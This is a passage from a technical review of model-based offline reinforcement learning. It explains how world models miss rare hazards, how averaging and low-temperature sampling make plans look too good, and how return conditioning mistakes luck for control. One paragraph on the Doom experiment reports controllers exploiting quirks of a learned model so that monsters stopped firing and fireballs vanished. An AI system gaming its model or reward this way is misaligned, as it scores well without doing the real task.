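The most serious risk is a failure that none of the models predict. When every network predicts that the robot can pass through a wall, as in Park and Lee's mazes, averaging over the models helps no more than assuming the worst of them. NEUBAY has a further weakness because it ends the rollout when an action is highly unfamiliar. The value network then has to estimate the rest of the return, often for states where it has had little or no training. If a failure is rare or random, the fitted model can miss it even when the dataset contains it.

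## How fitted models lose the bad outcomes of random events

Even when an action occurs many times in the data, a fitted model can misestimate how often it ends badly. The bad outcome may not have happened in the recorded attempts, the model may blend it with the good outcomes, or a rollout may leave it out because it is improbable.

### Hazards too rare for the records

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident and the dataset contains 50 tries of it. The probability that none of them ended in an accident is

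$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61.$$

Suppose an action causes an accident 1% of the time, and a dataset records 50 independent tries of it. In about 61% of such datasets the accident never happens, so a maximum-likelihood fit gives it a probability of zero. In another 31% it happens once and the fit gives 2%, and in the rest the fit gives 4% or more. The estimate is right on average across datasets, but in most of them it makes the action look safe.

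Suppose overtaking the leader is worth 75 metres if all goes well, staying behind is worth 70, and an accident subtracts 1,000. With a 1% chance of an accident, overtaking is worth 65 on average, so staying behind is better. If the 50 records of overtaking include one accident, the model's estimate is 55 and the planner stays behind. If they include none, the estimate is 75 and the planner wrongly overtakes, which happens in 61% of datasets. Having more options makes this worse. If there are 20 ways to overtake, each with the same hazard and its own 50 records, about 12 will have no recorded accidents, and the planner will pick one of those.

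An ensemble may not reveal that the data lack a bad outcome. Its networks train on the same records or on random resamples of them, and resampling cannot add an accident that nobody recorded. The networks may all predict an accident rate of zero, although 50 tries without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 5.8%. A 1% hazard needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of being recorded at least once, and no number of tries is enough if whoever compiled the data left out the failures.

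One old remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary accident and one imaginary safe try to the counts. After 50 tries without an accident, the estimated risk is 1/52, or 1.9%, and the planner does not overtake. Even if overtaking is safe, the planner will not overtake until it has records of about 200 tries without an accident. An uncertainty penalty has the same trade-off. Laplace's rule works only if the designer has thought of the accident as a possible outcome.

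Maximum likelihood also barely penalizes a model for getting the probability of a rare hazard wrong, even when the data contain that hazard. Lowering the predicted probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the average log-likelihood by only 0.014 per record, but it cuts the expected loss from accidents from 10 metres to 1. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) similarly notes that outliers have little effect on one-step likelihood but may compound over a rollout. It also notes that D4RL's simulated robots are deterministic. High scores on those tasks are therefore no evidence that a method can handle random hazards.

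### Averaging several outcomes into one

The usual world model in this field outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean and a variance for each component of the next state. When it is fitted by maximum likelihood to many records of one situation, its mean and variance match those of the recorded outcomes. Suppose that some seconds after the follower's decision, the leader is standing still half the time and driving at 10 metres per second the other half. The fitted distribution then has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its most likely prediction is a speed that never occurs. About 45% of its samples lie between 2 and 8 metres per second, and another 32% have the leader reversing or driving faster than 10. The model also samples each component separately, so it can combine the position of a leader that stopped with the speed of one that did not.

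A deterministic model trained to minimise squared error predicts only the mean of the possible outcomes. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on videos of two shapes in a box. Whenever a shape hits a wall, it either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability, so the researchers could list every possible future. A deterministic model's predictions differed from the nearest possible future by 15.7 on average. The error was 4.35 for the paper's model, FlowWM, which samples different futures, and about 1 when the researchers measured positions from the real future frames.

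FlowWM also did better at predicting where objects would be in real driving scenes, with a detection score of 20.9 against 15.2. However, that score uses the best of three sampled futures, which cannot help a model that always predicts the same future. Neither test involved choosing actions.

### When the average next state looks too good

Let $X$ be the random next state, $\mu=\mathbb{E}[X]$ its average, and $V$ the value function. A planner that looks only at the average next state values an action at $V(\mu)$, whereas the correct value is $\mathbb{E}[V(X)]$. Jensen's inequality determines which is larger. If $V$ is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, it never rises above its tangent at $\mu$:

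$$V(X)\ \le\ V(\mu)+V'(\mu)(X-\mu).$$

The last term has mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[V(X)]\le V(\mu)$ and the planner overstates the value. If $V$ is convex, the inequality reverses and the planner understates it. For a smooth $V$ and a moderate variance $\sigma^2$, the overstatement is about $-\tfrac12V''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$, so doubling the standard deviation of outcomes roughly quadruples the error.

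Safety margins tend to make value functions concave, because losing the last few metres of distance matters much more than gaining a few extra. Suppose a follower drives at full speed, and the leader is equally likely to brake or speed up. If the leader brakes, the follower ends up 2 metres behind and then crashes, for a return of −30. If the leader speeds up, the follower ends up 18 metres behind, for a return of 100. A gap of 10 metres would also give a return of 100, so a planner that uses only the average gap of 10 metres values full speed at 100, although its true value is 35. More data would not help, because the average gap is already correct.

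The opposite error, undervaluing an action, arises when the agent can respond to what happens. Suppose a side road leads to a gain of 40 or a loss of 40, each equally likely, but the driver can see which it is and turn back without losing anything. The planner values the road at zero, the average outcome, but it is worth 20 because the driver can take the gain and avoid the loss. The two kinds of error do not cancel out in the planner's choice, because a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated ones, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

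When the value function is linear, the two values are equal. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) proved that planning on the expected next state then loses nothing compared with using the full distribution. The value has to be linear only in the features that describe the state, and designers can choose those features. For example, if one feature is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a crash. If that probability is one half, planning on the expected state gives the correct value for full speed, $100-130\times0.5=35$.

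A follow-up, *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021), found that in random environments this works for the values of states but not for the values of actions. The failure follows from Jensen's inequality, because updating an action's value usually involves taking the value of the best action in the next state, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex.

*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tested the effect of averaging with a simulated robot that hidden randomness sends past an obstacle on one side or the other. The world model predicted a mixture of Gaussians, which can have a separate peak for each route. Two planners used the same trained model and chose from the same actions. The planner that scored only the average path collided in 55.6% of runs, while the planner that scored each sampled path and averaged the scores collided in 0.25%. Some average paths cleared the obstacle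 even though one of the two real routes hit it.

In Huang's experiment, averaging also led to too much caution. When the model was a single broad Gaussian and the planner used its whole distribution, the robot never collided but took a path about 25% longer, because the model predicted many positions between the two routes. When the model predicted the two routes as exact lines, with no scatter around them, the robot collided in 6% of runs. These were small, controlled simulations, but the first comparison is unusually clean because only the use of the predictions differed.

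### Leaving out the improbable

A model with the right probabilities can still produce rollouts without bad outcomes if each step takes the most likely outcome. If the leader brakes one time in ten, it never brakes in these rollouts, and full speed looks worth 100 instead of 87. With a 1% chance of an accident per step, a 50-step rollout of this kind never contains an accident, while 39% of real runs do.

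Sampling at low *temperature* is a milder version. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ uses the probabilities

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. A 10% chance of braking becomes 1.2% at $\tau=0.5$ and about three in ten billion at $\tau=0.1$. Above 1 the distortion reverses, and at $\tau=2$ the chance rises to 25%.

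### The Doom experiment

The classic demonstration is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next compressed image as a mixture of five Gaussians, along with the probability that the player had died. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and varies the controllers that survive longest. They tested the controller in the real game, and repeated the training and testing with the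 model's predictions sampled at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the player did, because the rollout never moved to the part of the mixture where a fireball forms. A controller trained at that temperature couldn't learn to dodge fireballs.

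In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber also saw the controller find ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as a case of an agent exploiting the quirks of a neural network. Exploitation explains these tricks, but not the result at a temperature of 0.1, where every policy would have scored about 2,100 in the model and there was nothing to exploit. It may also explain why the controller trained at a temperature of 1 still did 277 steps worse in the game than in the model.

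Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made tricks less reliable. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of predictions fails when the sequence varies. At 1.15, the fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The real game was easier for a controller that could cope with this. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game varied less from run to run.

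Raising the temperature is a crude correction because it makes every improbable outcome more likely, whether good or bad. In a task with rare strokes of luck, it would add to overoptimism. Finding the best temperature also required scores from the real game. One source of optimism remained at every temperature, because the model declared the player dead only when the predicted probability of death was above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this rule more stable than sampling, but it makes ten successive frames with a 10% risk each harmless, while a real player would survive them only 35% of the time.

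### Models that keep several outcomes

Mixtures like those in Doom and in Huang's robot task can represent braking and speeding up separately. On the robot task, the predicted probabilities of the two routes were off by only 1.6 percentage points on average. But a mixture can still make the bad outcome far too unlikely over several steps. If the model draws braking or speeding up afresh at each of ten steps, it gives a leader that brakes throughout a probability of 1 in 1,024 instead of one half. Huang tested this on simulated videos in which an object turns up, turns down or goes straight. When the model drew a new component for each frame, 99.6% of sampled paths switched between these futures, compared with none when it drew one component for the whole path.

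A different approach drops the fixed number of peaks. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, trained a network $g_\theta(s,a,z)$ that turns a state, an action and a random vector $z$ into a next state and reward. For each recorded outcome $y_i$, training draws $m$ random vectors, generates an outcome from each, and adjusts the network to bring only the nearest one closer to the record:

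$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \min_{1\le j\le m}\left\|g_\theta(s_i,a_i,z_j)-y_i\right\|^2 .$$

A record of braking therefore moves only the prediction already closest to braking, so the others can still represent speeding up. With $m=1$, the objective would be ordinary squared error and the network would learn the average.

A model can cover an outcome and still give it the wrong probability. Suppose the network can generate only the two real outcomes, and braking has a true probability of 10%. With $m=4$, the value in WIMLE's list of settings, the objective is lowest when the network generates braking about 32% of the time, the same distortion as sampling from the true probabilities at a temperature of 3. In this simplified case, the method keeps rare outcomes by generating them too often. The network still can't generate a hazard that is missing from the records, except by accident.

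WIMLE trains seven such networks and measures the spread $\sigma$ of their predictions over both networks and random vectors, so $\sigma$ includes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. When training the value estimates, it weights each generated step by $1/(\sigma+1)$. Unlike a penalty, this weight does not lower the reward. For a given state and action, the weight is the same whether the leader brakes or speeds up, so the average over outcomes stays correct if the value network is flexible enough.

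Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 simulated control tasks. On the hardest group, in which dog and humanoid bodies walk and run, it scored 0.80 after 500,000 steps, compared with 0.60 for the next best method. After a million steps, the scores were 0.90 and 0.86. When they replaced the model with a single Gaussian and kept everything else the same, the results were clearly worse, but they report that comparison for only one task, a running humanoid.

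In these tests, WIMLE kept collecting new data from the environment with its current policy, and those data could correct an overoptimistic model. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work with a fixed dataset.

Benechehab and colleagues used fixed datasets from a simulated hopping robot. Their model predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each given the ones before, so the components fit together. With MOPO's penalty, it scored 67.0 on data from a half-trained policy, compared with 33.1 for a network that predicts the components independently and 14.1 for an ensemble of such networks. On random data, the ensemble did just as well as their model. Each score averages only three training runs. The model's prediction for each component still had a single peak, so the improvement came from better estimates of the model's own error, not from keeping separate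 outcomes apart.

Even a model with exactly the right distribution of outcomes doesn't stop a planner from searching it for the single luckiest trajectory.

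## Planning and return conditioning that mistake luck for control

A planner with a perfect model and unlimited data can still expect far more reward than it will get, because it may treat a random event as a result of its own action. Villaflor and colleagues illustrate this with a five-state example. An agent starts in $s_0$ and chooses once between two actions, after which the episode ends. Action 1 leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth −10, and action 2 leads with equal probability to a state worth 6 or a state worth 4. Action 2 is better both on average (5 versus 0) and in the worst case (4 versus −10).

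Suppose the data come from a policy that picks the two actions at random, and the model has learned every probability exactly. Trajectory Transformer's beam search extends actions and resulting states together, so it compares four trajectories, with returns of 10, 6, 4 and −10. It keeps the best one, predicts a return of 10, and takes action 1, whose average return is 0.

Return conditioning leads to the same choice. The usual target for Decision Transformer is the highest return in the data, which is 10 here, and every trajectory with that return began with action 1. A target of 6 or 4 would lead to action 2, but choosing such a target requires knowing which returns are realistic. Villaflor and colleagues add that with a low target, the agent may do too little when the environment turns out to be favourable.

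### What conditioning does to the next state

Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from. Let $E$ be the event that a trajectory reaches the desired return, and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. Among the recorded trajectories in which $E$ occurred, the probability of an action is

$$P(a\mid s,E)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(E\mid s,a)}{P(E\mid s)}.$$

This is the policy that return conditioning learns from unlimited data, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, point out. It favours actions that often preceded the desired return. But selecting trajectories by their return also changes how the environment appears to respond:

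$$P(s'\mid s,a,E)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{P(E\mid s,a,s')}{P(E\mid s,a)}.$$

For a return of 10, $P(E\mid s_0,a)$ is one half for action 1 and zero for action 2, so the policy always takes action 1. In the selected trajectories, action 1 always leads to the good state, because the selection removed the cases where it did not. The agent can copy the action, but it will reach the good state only half the time.

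In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state can lead to only one next state, so selection cannot change the transition probabilities. *You Can't Count on Luck* argues that the standard benchmarks hide the problem because their simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so.

### Control as inference

The same error appears in a mathematical framework that treats decision-making as a form of statistical inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each time step a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which is 1 if the step is "optimal", with probability $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$. This requires rewards of at most zero, which subtracting a constant can ensure. The agent then infers which actions it probably took, given that every step was optimal. Under this condition, the probability of a trajectory is

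$$p(\tau\mid\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1)\ \propto\ \Big[p(s_1)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

If the environment is deterministic, the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable, as it should be. If it is random, the condition changes the transitions as well as the actions, and the value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[\exp V(s')\right].$$

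Levine warns that a single very good outcome can dominate this expression even if the other outcomes are likely and terrible. In the five-state example, action 1 has a value of 9.31 and action 2 has 5.43. An agent that chooses in proportion to $\exp(Q)$, as the framework prescribes, takes action 1 about 98% of the time. The inferred probability that action 1 leads to −10 falls from one half to about two in a billion.

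Levine explains this as the behavior of an agent that assumes it can influence the environment, with a penalty that depends on how far its assumed probabilities are from the true ones. Here, turning a one-half chance of the good state into a near certainty adds a penalty of only $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the value is 9.31 rather than 10.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a version with a temperature $\alpha$, in which the second term is $\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(V/\alpha)]$. A higher temperature reduces the optimism but also makes the agent's choices more random. In the five-state example, the agent chooses action 2 at most about 53% of the time at any temperature.

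Levine's remedy holds the transition probabilities fixed and infers only the policy. The value of an action is then $r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which gives 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Even at a temperature of 1, the agent now takes action 2 over 99% of the time.

### A world model trained to be optimistic

Some methods build this optimism into the world model on purpose. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained a model and a policy together on a single objective, to address objective mismatch. Their objective treats the return of a trajectory as the probability that it solves the task. The model that maximises it is not the most accurate one. It generates trajectories with probability

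$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\int p(\tau')\,R(\tau')\,d\tau'},$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the true probability under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ is the return, which has to be positive. A trajectory with twice the return therefore appears twice as often relative to its true frequency. The average return in this model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[R]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[R^2]}{\mathbb{E}_p[R]}=\mathbb{E}_p[R]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(R)}{\mathbb{E}_p[R]},$$

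so the overestimate is the variance of the return divided by its mean. To apply this to the five-state example, add 10 to every return to make them non-negative. Action 1 then pays 20 or 0 and action 2 pays 16 or 14, with true averages of 10 and 15. The return-weighted model values action 1 at 20 and action 2 at 15.07, so a planner that used it with the ordinary reward would choose action 1.

Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by changing the reward too. In the simplest case, a single decision, the new reward is $\log R+\log(p/q)$, which penalises outcomes that the model generates more often than the environment does. For action 1, the model always generates the outcome worth 20, at twice its true frequency, so the value is $\log 20-\log 2=\log 10$. For action 2, it is $\log 15$. These are the logarithms of the true averages, so the ranking is correct again.

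In longer problems, the changed reward gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the true return. The ratio $p/q$ is unknown in practice, so a classifier estimates it by learning to tell real transitions from generated ones. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. The method also keeps collecting real transitions, and the paper suggests that the model's optimism can help with exploration.

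### Choosing after the outcome is known

All these errors involve choosing an action as if one already knew how the random events would turn out. Let $\xi$ stand for those events and $R(a,\xi)$ for the return of action $a$. Then

$$\max_{a,\xi}R(a,\xi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\max_a R(a,\xi)\right]\ \ge\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[R(a,\xi)\right].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value. The right-hand one holds because the best action for each $\xi$ earns at least as much as any fixed action, so choosing the best action for each $\xi$ also earns at least as much on average.

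The quantity on the right is what an agent can expect if it must act before knowing how chance events will turn out. In the five-state example it is 5. An agent that could see both coin tosses beforehand would take action 1 whenever that would yield 10 and action 2 otherwise, and would average 7.5 if the tosses were independent. The luckiest trajectory yields 10. For the car behind the leader, the corresponding values are 70, 85 and 100 metres.

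The inequality on the right has the same form as the optimizer's curse, with random events in place of estimation errors. More data reduces estimation errors, but it does not reduce the environment's randomness or the overestimate that randomness causes.

Some planners use the middle quantity deliberately, because deterministic problems are easier to solve. They draw the random events in advance, find the best plan for each draw and average the results. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) notes that this average is an upper bound on the true value, since each plan uses information the agent won't have. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) describes a more careful version, which fixes the current action before averaging over the draws, so only later decisions benefit from hindsight. This version ranks the two actions correctly in the five-state example, because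 that example has no later decisions.

A *hindsight bias* remains for later decisions. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 6 now, or wait one step and then choose between action 1 and action 2. Waiting is worth 5, but the planner calculates its value as 7.5 because it treats the agent as already knowing the coin tosses when it chooses. The agent therefore waits instead of taking the 6.

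### Which goals conditioning can reach

In the five-state example, a target of 10 makes the agent take the wrong action every time. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives a gambling example where conditioning favours the right action but still promises too much. One of three actions always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and the data come from a policy that picks all three equally often. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble that is worth −2.5 on average. A policy that copies these trajectories earns

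$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17.$$

So an agent that aims for 1 loses money on average, even though it could have chosen an action that guarantees 1. More data would not change these proportions. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

The paper also proves which goals an agent can reach reliably by conditioning. Let $I(\tau)$ be any summary of a trajectory, such as its return, and let the goal be $I(\tau)=z$. Assume unlimited data, a policy that remembers the whole history, and a goal that occurs in the data. The policy then always reaches the goal if and only if, at every step,

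$$p_{\pi_b}(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p_{\pi_b}(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z).$$

The condition requires that knowing a trajectory reached the goal gives no new information about how the environment responded to the actions. If it holds, the policy's trajectories have the same distribution as the recorded ones that reached the goal, so they all reach it. Conversely, if the policy always reaches the goal, selecting for success removes none of its trajectories and cannot distort the transitions.

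In the five-state example, a return of 10 fails this test, and so does a return of 6, because an agent that aims for 6 gets 4 half the time. The goals "take action 2" and "take an action whose average return is 5" both pass. ESPER, the method the paper proposes, is based on the second kind of goal.

An earlier draft of the theorem allowed policies without memory, until a counterexample from *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) showed that this was wrong. To see why memory matters, suppose an agent picks left or right twice, nothing else happens, and the goal is to pick the same side both times. An agent that remembers its first choice can always repeat it, but one without memory picks each side half the time at both steps, so it succeeds only half the time even though the environment is deterministic.

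### How much randomness is too much

Real environments are rarely fully deterministic, so it matters how much a little randomness can hurt. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

- The behaviour policy reaches the target return with probability at least $\alpha_f$ from every starting state.
- After any action, the next state and reward differ from a fixed prediction with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
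- The target falls by the amount of each reward the agent collects, so it always equals the return still to be earned.

If $f(s_1)$ is the target at the start and $\pi_f$ the resulting policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\ \le\ \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2.$$

The left-hand side is the target return minus the return obtained, which is the overoptimism of return conditioning. Suppose a task has ten steps and one trajectory in ten reaches the target. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the bound is 0.12. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 12, which is more than the highest possible return, so the bound no longer limits the overoptimism.

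The factor $1/\alpha_f$ appears because a rare return is more likely to be due to luck. Suppose a safe action always yields a return of 0.99, a risky one yields 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0, and the data contain both equally often. Only the risky action ever yields 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.01 on average. Lowering the target to 0.99 solves the problem because the policy then always chooses the safe action.

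In another example from the same paper, no target return produces the best policy. A good action gives a reward of 1 with 99% probability, but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time. A bad action gives a reward of 1 with 1% probability, and the policy takes it 99% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes. A policy conditioned on success chooses each action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.99.

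Return conditioning can also fail in a deterministic environment if the data contain too few good trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which only very high targets lead to the right first action. The random behaviour policy reaches such returns in at most one in $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that learn the values of individual steps do not need a complete good trajectory in the data, because they can combine good parts of different ones.

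### Why conditioning on success can still be safe

Imitating successes is widely used despite these failures. For example, developers often train language models further on the models' own answers that met some standard. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this kind of imitation cannot make a policy worse, as long as it is exact and "success" matches the real objective.

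Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of eventual success after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the behaviour policy, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over that policy's actions. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

If the agent uses $\pi_+$ for one step and the old policy afterwards, its probability of success is

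$$\sum_a\pi_+(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\left[Q(s,a)^2\right]}{V(s)}=V(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_b}\left(Q(s,a)\right)}{V(s)}.$$

Variance is never negative, so this is at least $V(s)$. The same holds in every state, so using $\pi_+$ at every step cannot lower the probability of success either. Luck does no harm here because $Q(s,a)$ already averages over each action's good and bad outcomes.

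The proof covers only outcomes that are either successes or failures. To handle other returns, Russo rescales them to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the five-state example, adding 10 and dividing by 20 turns the returns 10, −10, 6 and 4 into success probabilities of 1, 0, 0.8 and 0.7. Action 1 then succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.75. If the original policy chooses at random, conditioning on success gives action 1 a probability of 40% and action 2 a probability of 60%, and the average return rises from 2.5 to 3.

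A common alternative is to count a trajectory as a success if its return reaches some threshold. The result then depends heavily on the threshold.

| What counts as a success | Success rate of action 1 | Success rate of action 2 | New probability of action 1 | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled return | 0.5 | 0.75 | 40% | 3.00 |
| Return of at least 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 3.33 |
| Return of at least 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.50 |
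| Return of at least 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |

A threshold of 4 does better than the rescaled return because it separates the two actions more sharply while still ranking them correctly. A threshold of 10 separates them even more sharply but ranks them in the wrong order. Russo's general formula for the one-step gain multiplies these two effects. One factor measures how much the success rate varies between actions relative to its average, and the other is the correlation between success under the threshold and success under the real objective.

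Russo illustrates the same trade-off with 100 actions. One reliably earns about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often earn close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds pick out the reliable action and improve the policy considerably, but very high ones favour the volatile actions and make the policy worse.

When the success criterion is right, the main weakness is that the policy may hardly improve. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of conditioning raises the success rate of a random policy from 50% to 50.005%, only a hundredth of the possible gain. The rescaling can also make the improvement small. If the designer allowed for returns between −100 and 100 in the five-state example, the average return would rise only from 2.5 to 2.56.

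### How much of the gain is luck

Russo's guarantee is about how well the new policy performs, and does not mean that the policy will do as well as the trajectories it imitates. In the five-state example with rescaled returns, the successful trajectories average a return of 7.04, but the policy trained on them gets 3.

For a single decision, the formula for return-weighted trajectories shows how much of the difference is luck. With non-negative returns, their average exceeds the behaviour policy's average by $\mathrm{Var}(R)/\mathbb{E}[R]$, which splits into two parts:

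$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a\left(\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]\right)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_a\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid a)\right]}{\mathbb{E}[R]}.$$

Variance between actions produces a real gain because the new policy can choose the better action more often, but variance within each action is luck that the policy cannot reproduce. Here the successful trajectories' average return is 4.54 above the behaviour policy's. Of that, 0.5 is a real gain and 4.04 is luck, so using their average to forecast the new policy's return would give a figure 4.04 too high.

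Russo's result is compatible with the earlier criticism because they measure the policy against different standards. *You Can't Count on Luck* compares the policy's return with its target, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compare it with that of the best possible policy. Russo compares it with the return of the policy that produced the data. In the example where no target works, the conditioned policy earns 0.5, about half of what is possible but 25 times what the behaviour policy earned. In the five-state example, conditioning lowers performance only when the success criterion, a return of 10, conflicts with the objective of a high average return.

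The guarantee applies to a single success criterion. Some methods instead label every trajectory with the outcome it reached and learn to pursue many goals from the same data. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that these methods do not necessarily improve the policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

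Luck also makes it harder to learn the success-conditioned policy from data. Bad luck will sometimes take the new policy into states that are rare in the successful trajectories, where it has had little training. If training leaves an average error of $\Delta$ on the successful trajectories, measured as excess log-loss, Russo bounds the resulting change in the success rate by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. Here $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the new policy visits a state and how often successful trajectories do. In a deterministic environment $M$ is 1, so $\Delta=0.02$ gives a bound of 10 percentage points. If $M$ is 4, the bound is 20 percentage points.

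### Repeating the conditioning

If one round of conditioning brings only a small improvement, repeating it may bring more. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, repeated conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. In the five-state example with rescaled returns, the probability of action 1 after $k$ rounds is $1/(1+1.5^k)$. It falls from 40% after one round to 12% after five and 2% after ten, when the average return is 4.9 out of a possible 5. With a threshold of 10, the policy takes only action 1 after the first round, so further rounds cannot bring action 2 back.

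For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For longer, discounted tasks, Brun and Sun's bound grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ that depends on the task. Their analysis assumes that the current policy's exact values are known in every round. One dataset can supply these values for a single decision, because an action's value does not depend on the policy. In longer tasks, an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards, so every round needs new estimates. Without new data, those estimates have to come from a world model or a learned Q-value, either of which may contain errors.

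## Methods that separate the agent's choices from chance

Beam search and return conditioning are overoptimistic because they select the environment's responses along with the agent's actions. In 2022, several groups proposed ways to select only the actions. Some methods plan against a range of possible responses, while others change the target so that luck doesn't affect it. An older technique, averaging over dice rolls in a game tree, also avoids the error but takes more computation.

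### SPLT: every behaviour against every predicted future

SPLT (Separated Latent Trajectory Transformer), which Villaflor and colleagues proposed together with the car example, fits two models to the same recordings. A policy model predicts the driver's next action, and a world model predicts the next state, the reward and the remaining return. Each model also receives a *latent variable*, a short code for whatever the past does not reveal about the rest of the trajectory. The policy model's code might represent how closely the driver intends to follow, and the world model's code might represent whether the car ahead is about to brake. During training, an encoder computes the code from the whole recorded segment, and the model uses the code to reconstruct the actions or states.

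Each code has at most four binary digits, which gives up to 16 behaviours and 16 futures. At every step, SPLT generates a rollout for each of the 256 combinations. If $\hat R_{ij}$ is the predicted return of behaviour $i$ in future $j$, it selects the behaviour

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\ \min_j\ \hat R_{ij},$$

takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. Because the codes stay fixed during a rollout, there are never more than 256 rollouts, however long they are. A search that branched into two outcomes at each of 20 steps would have over a million.

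On the car task, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
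| Imitation of the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |

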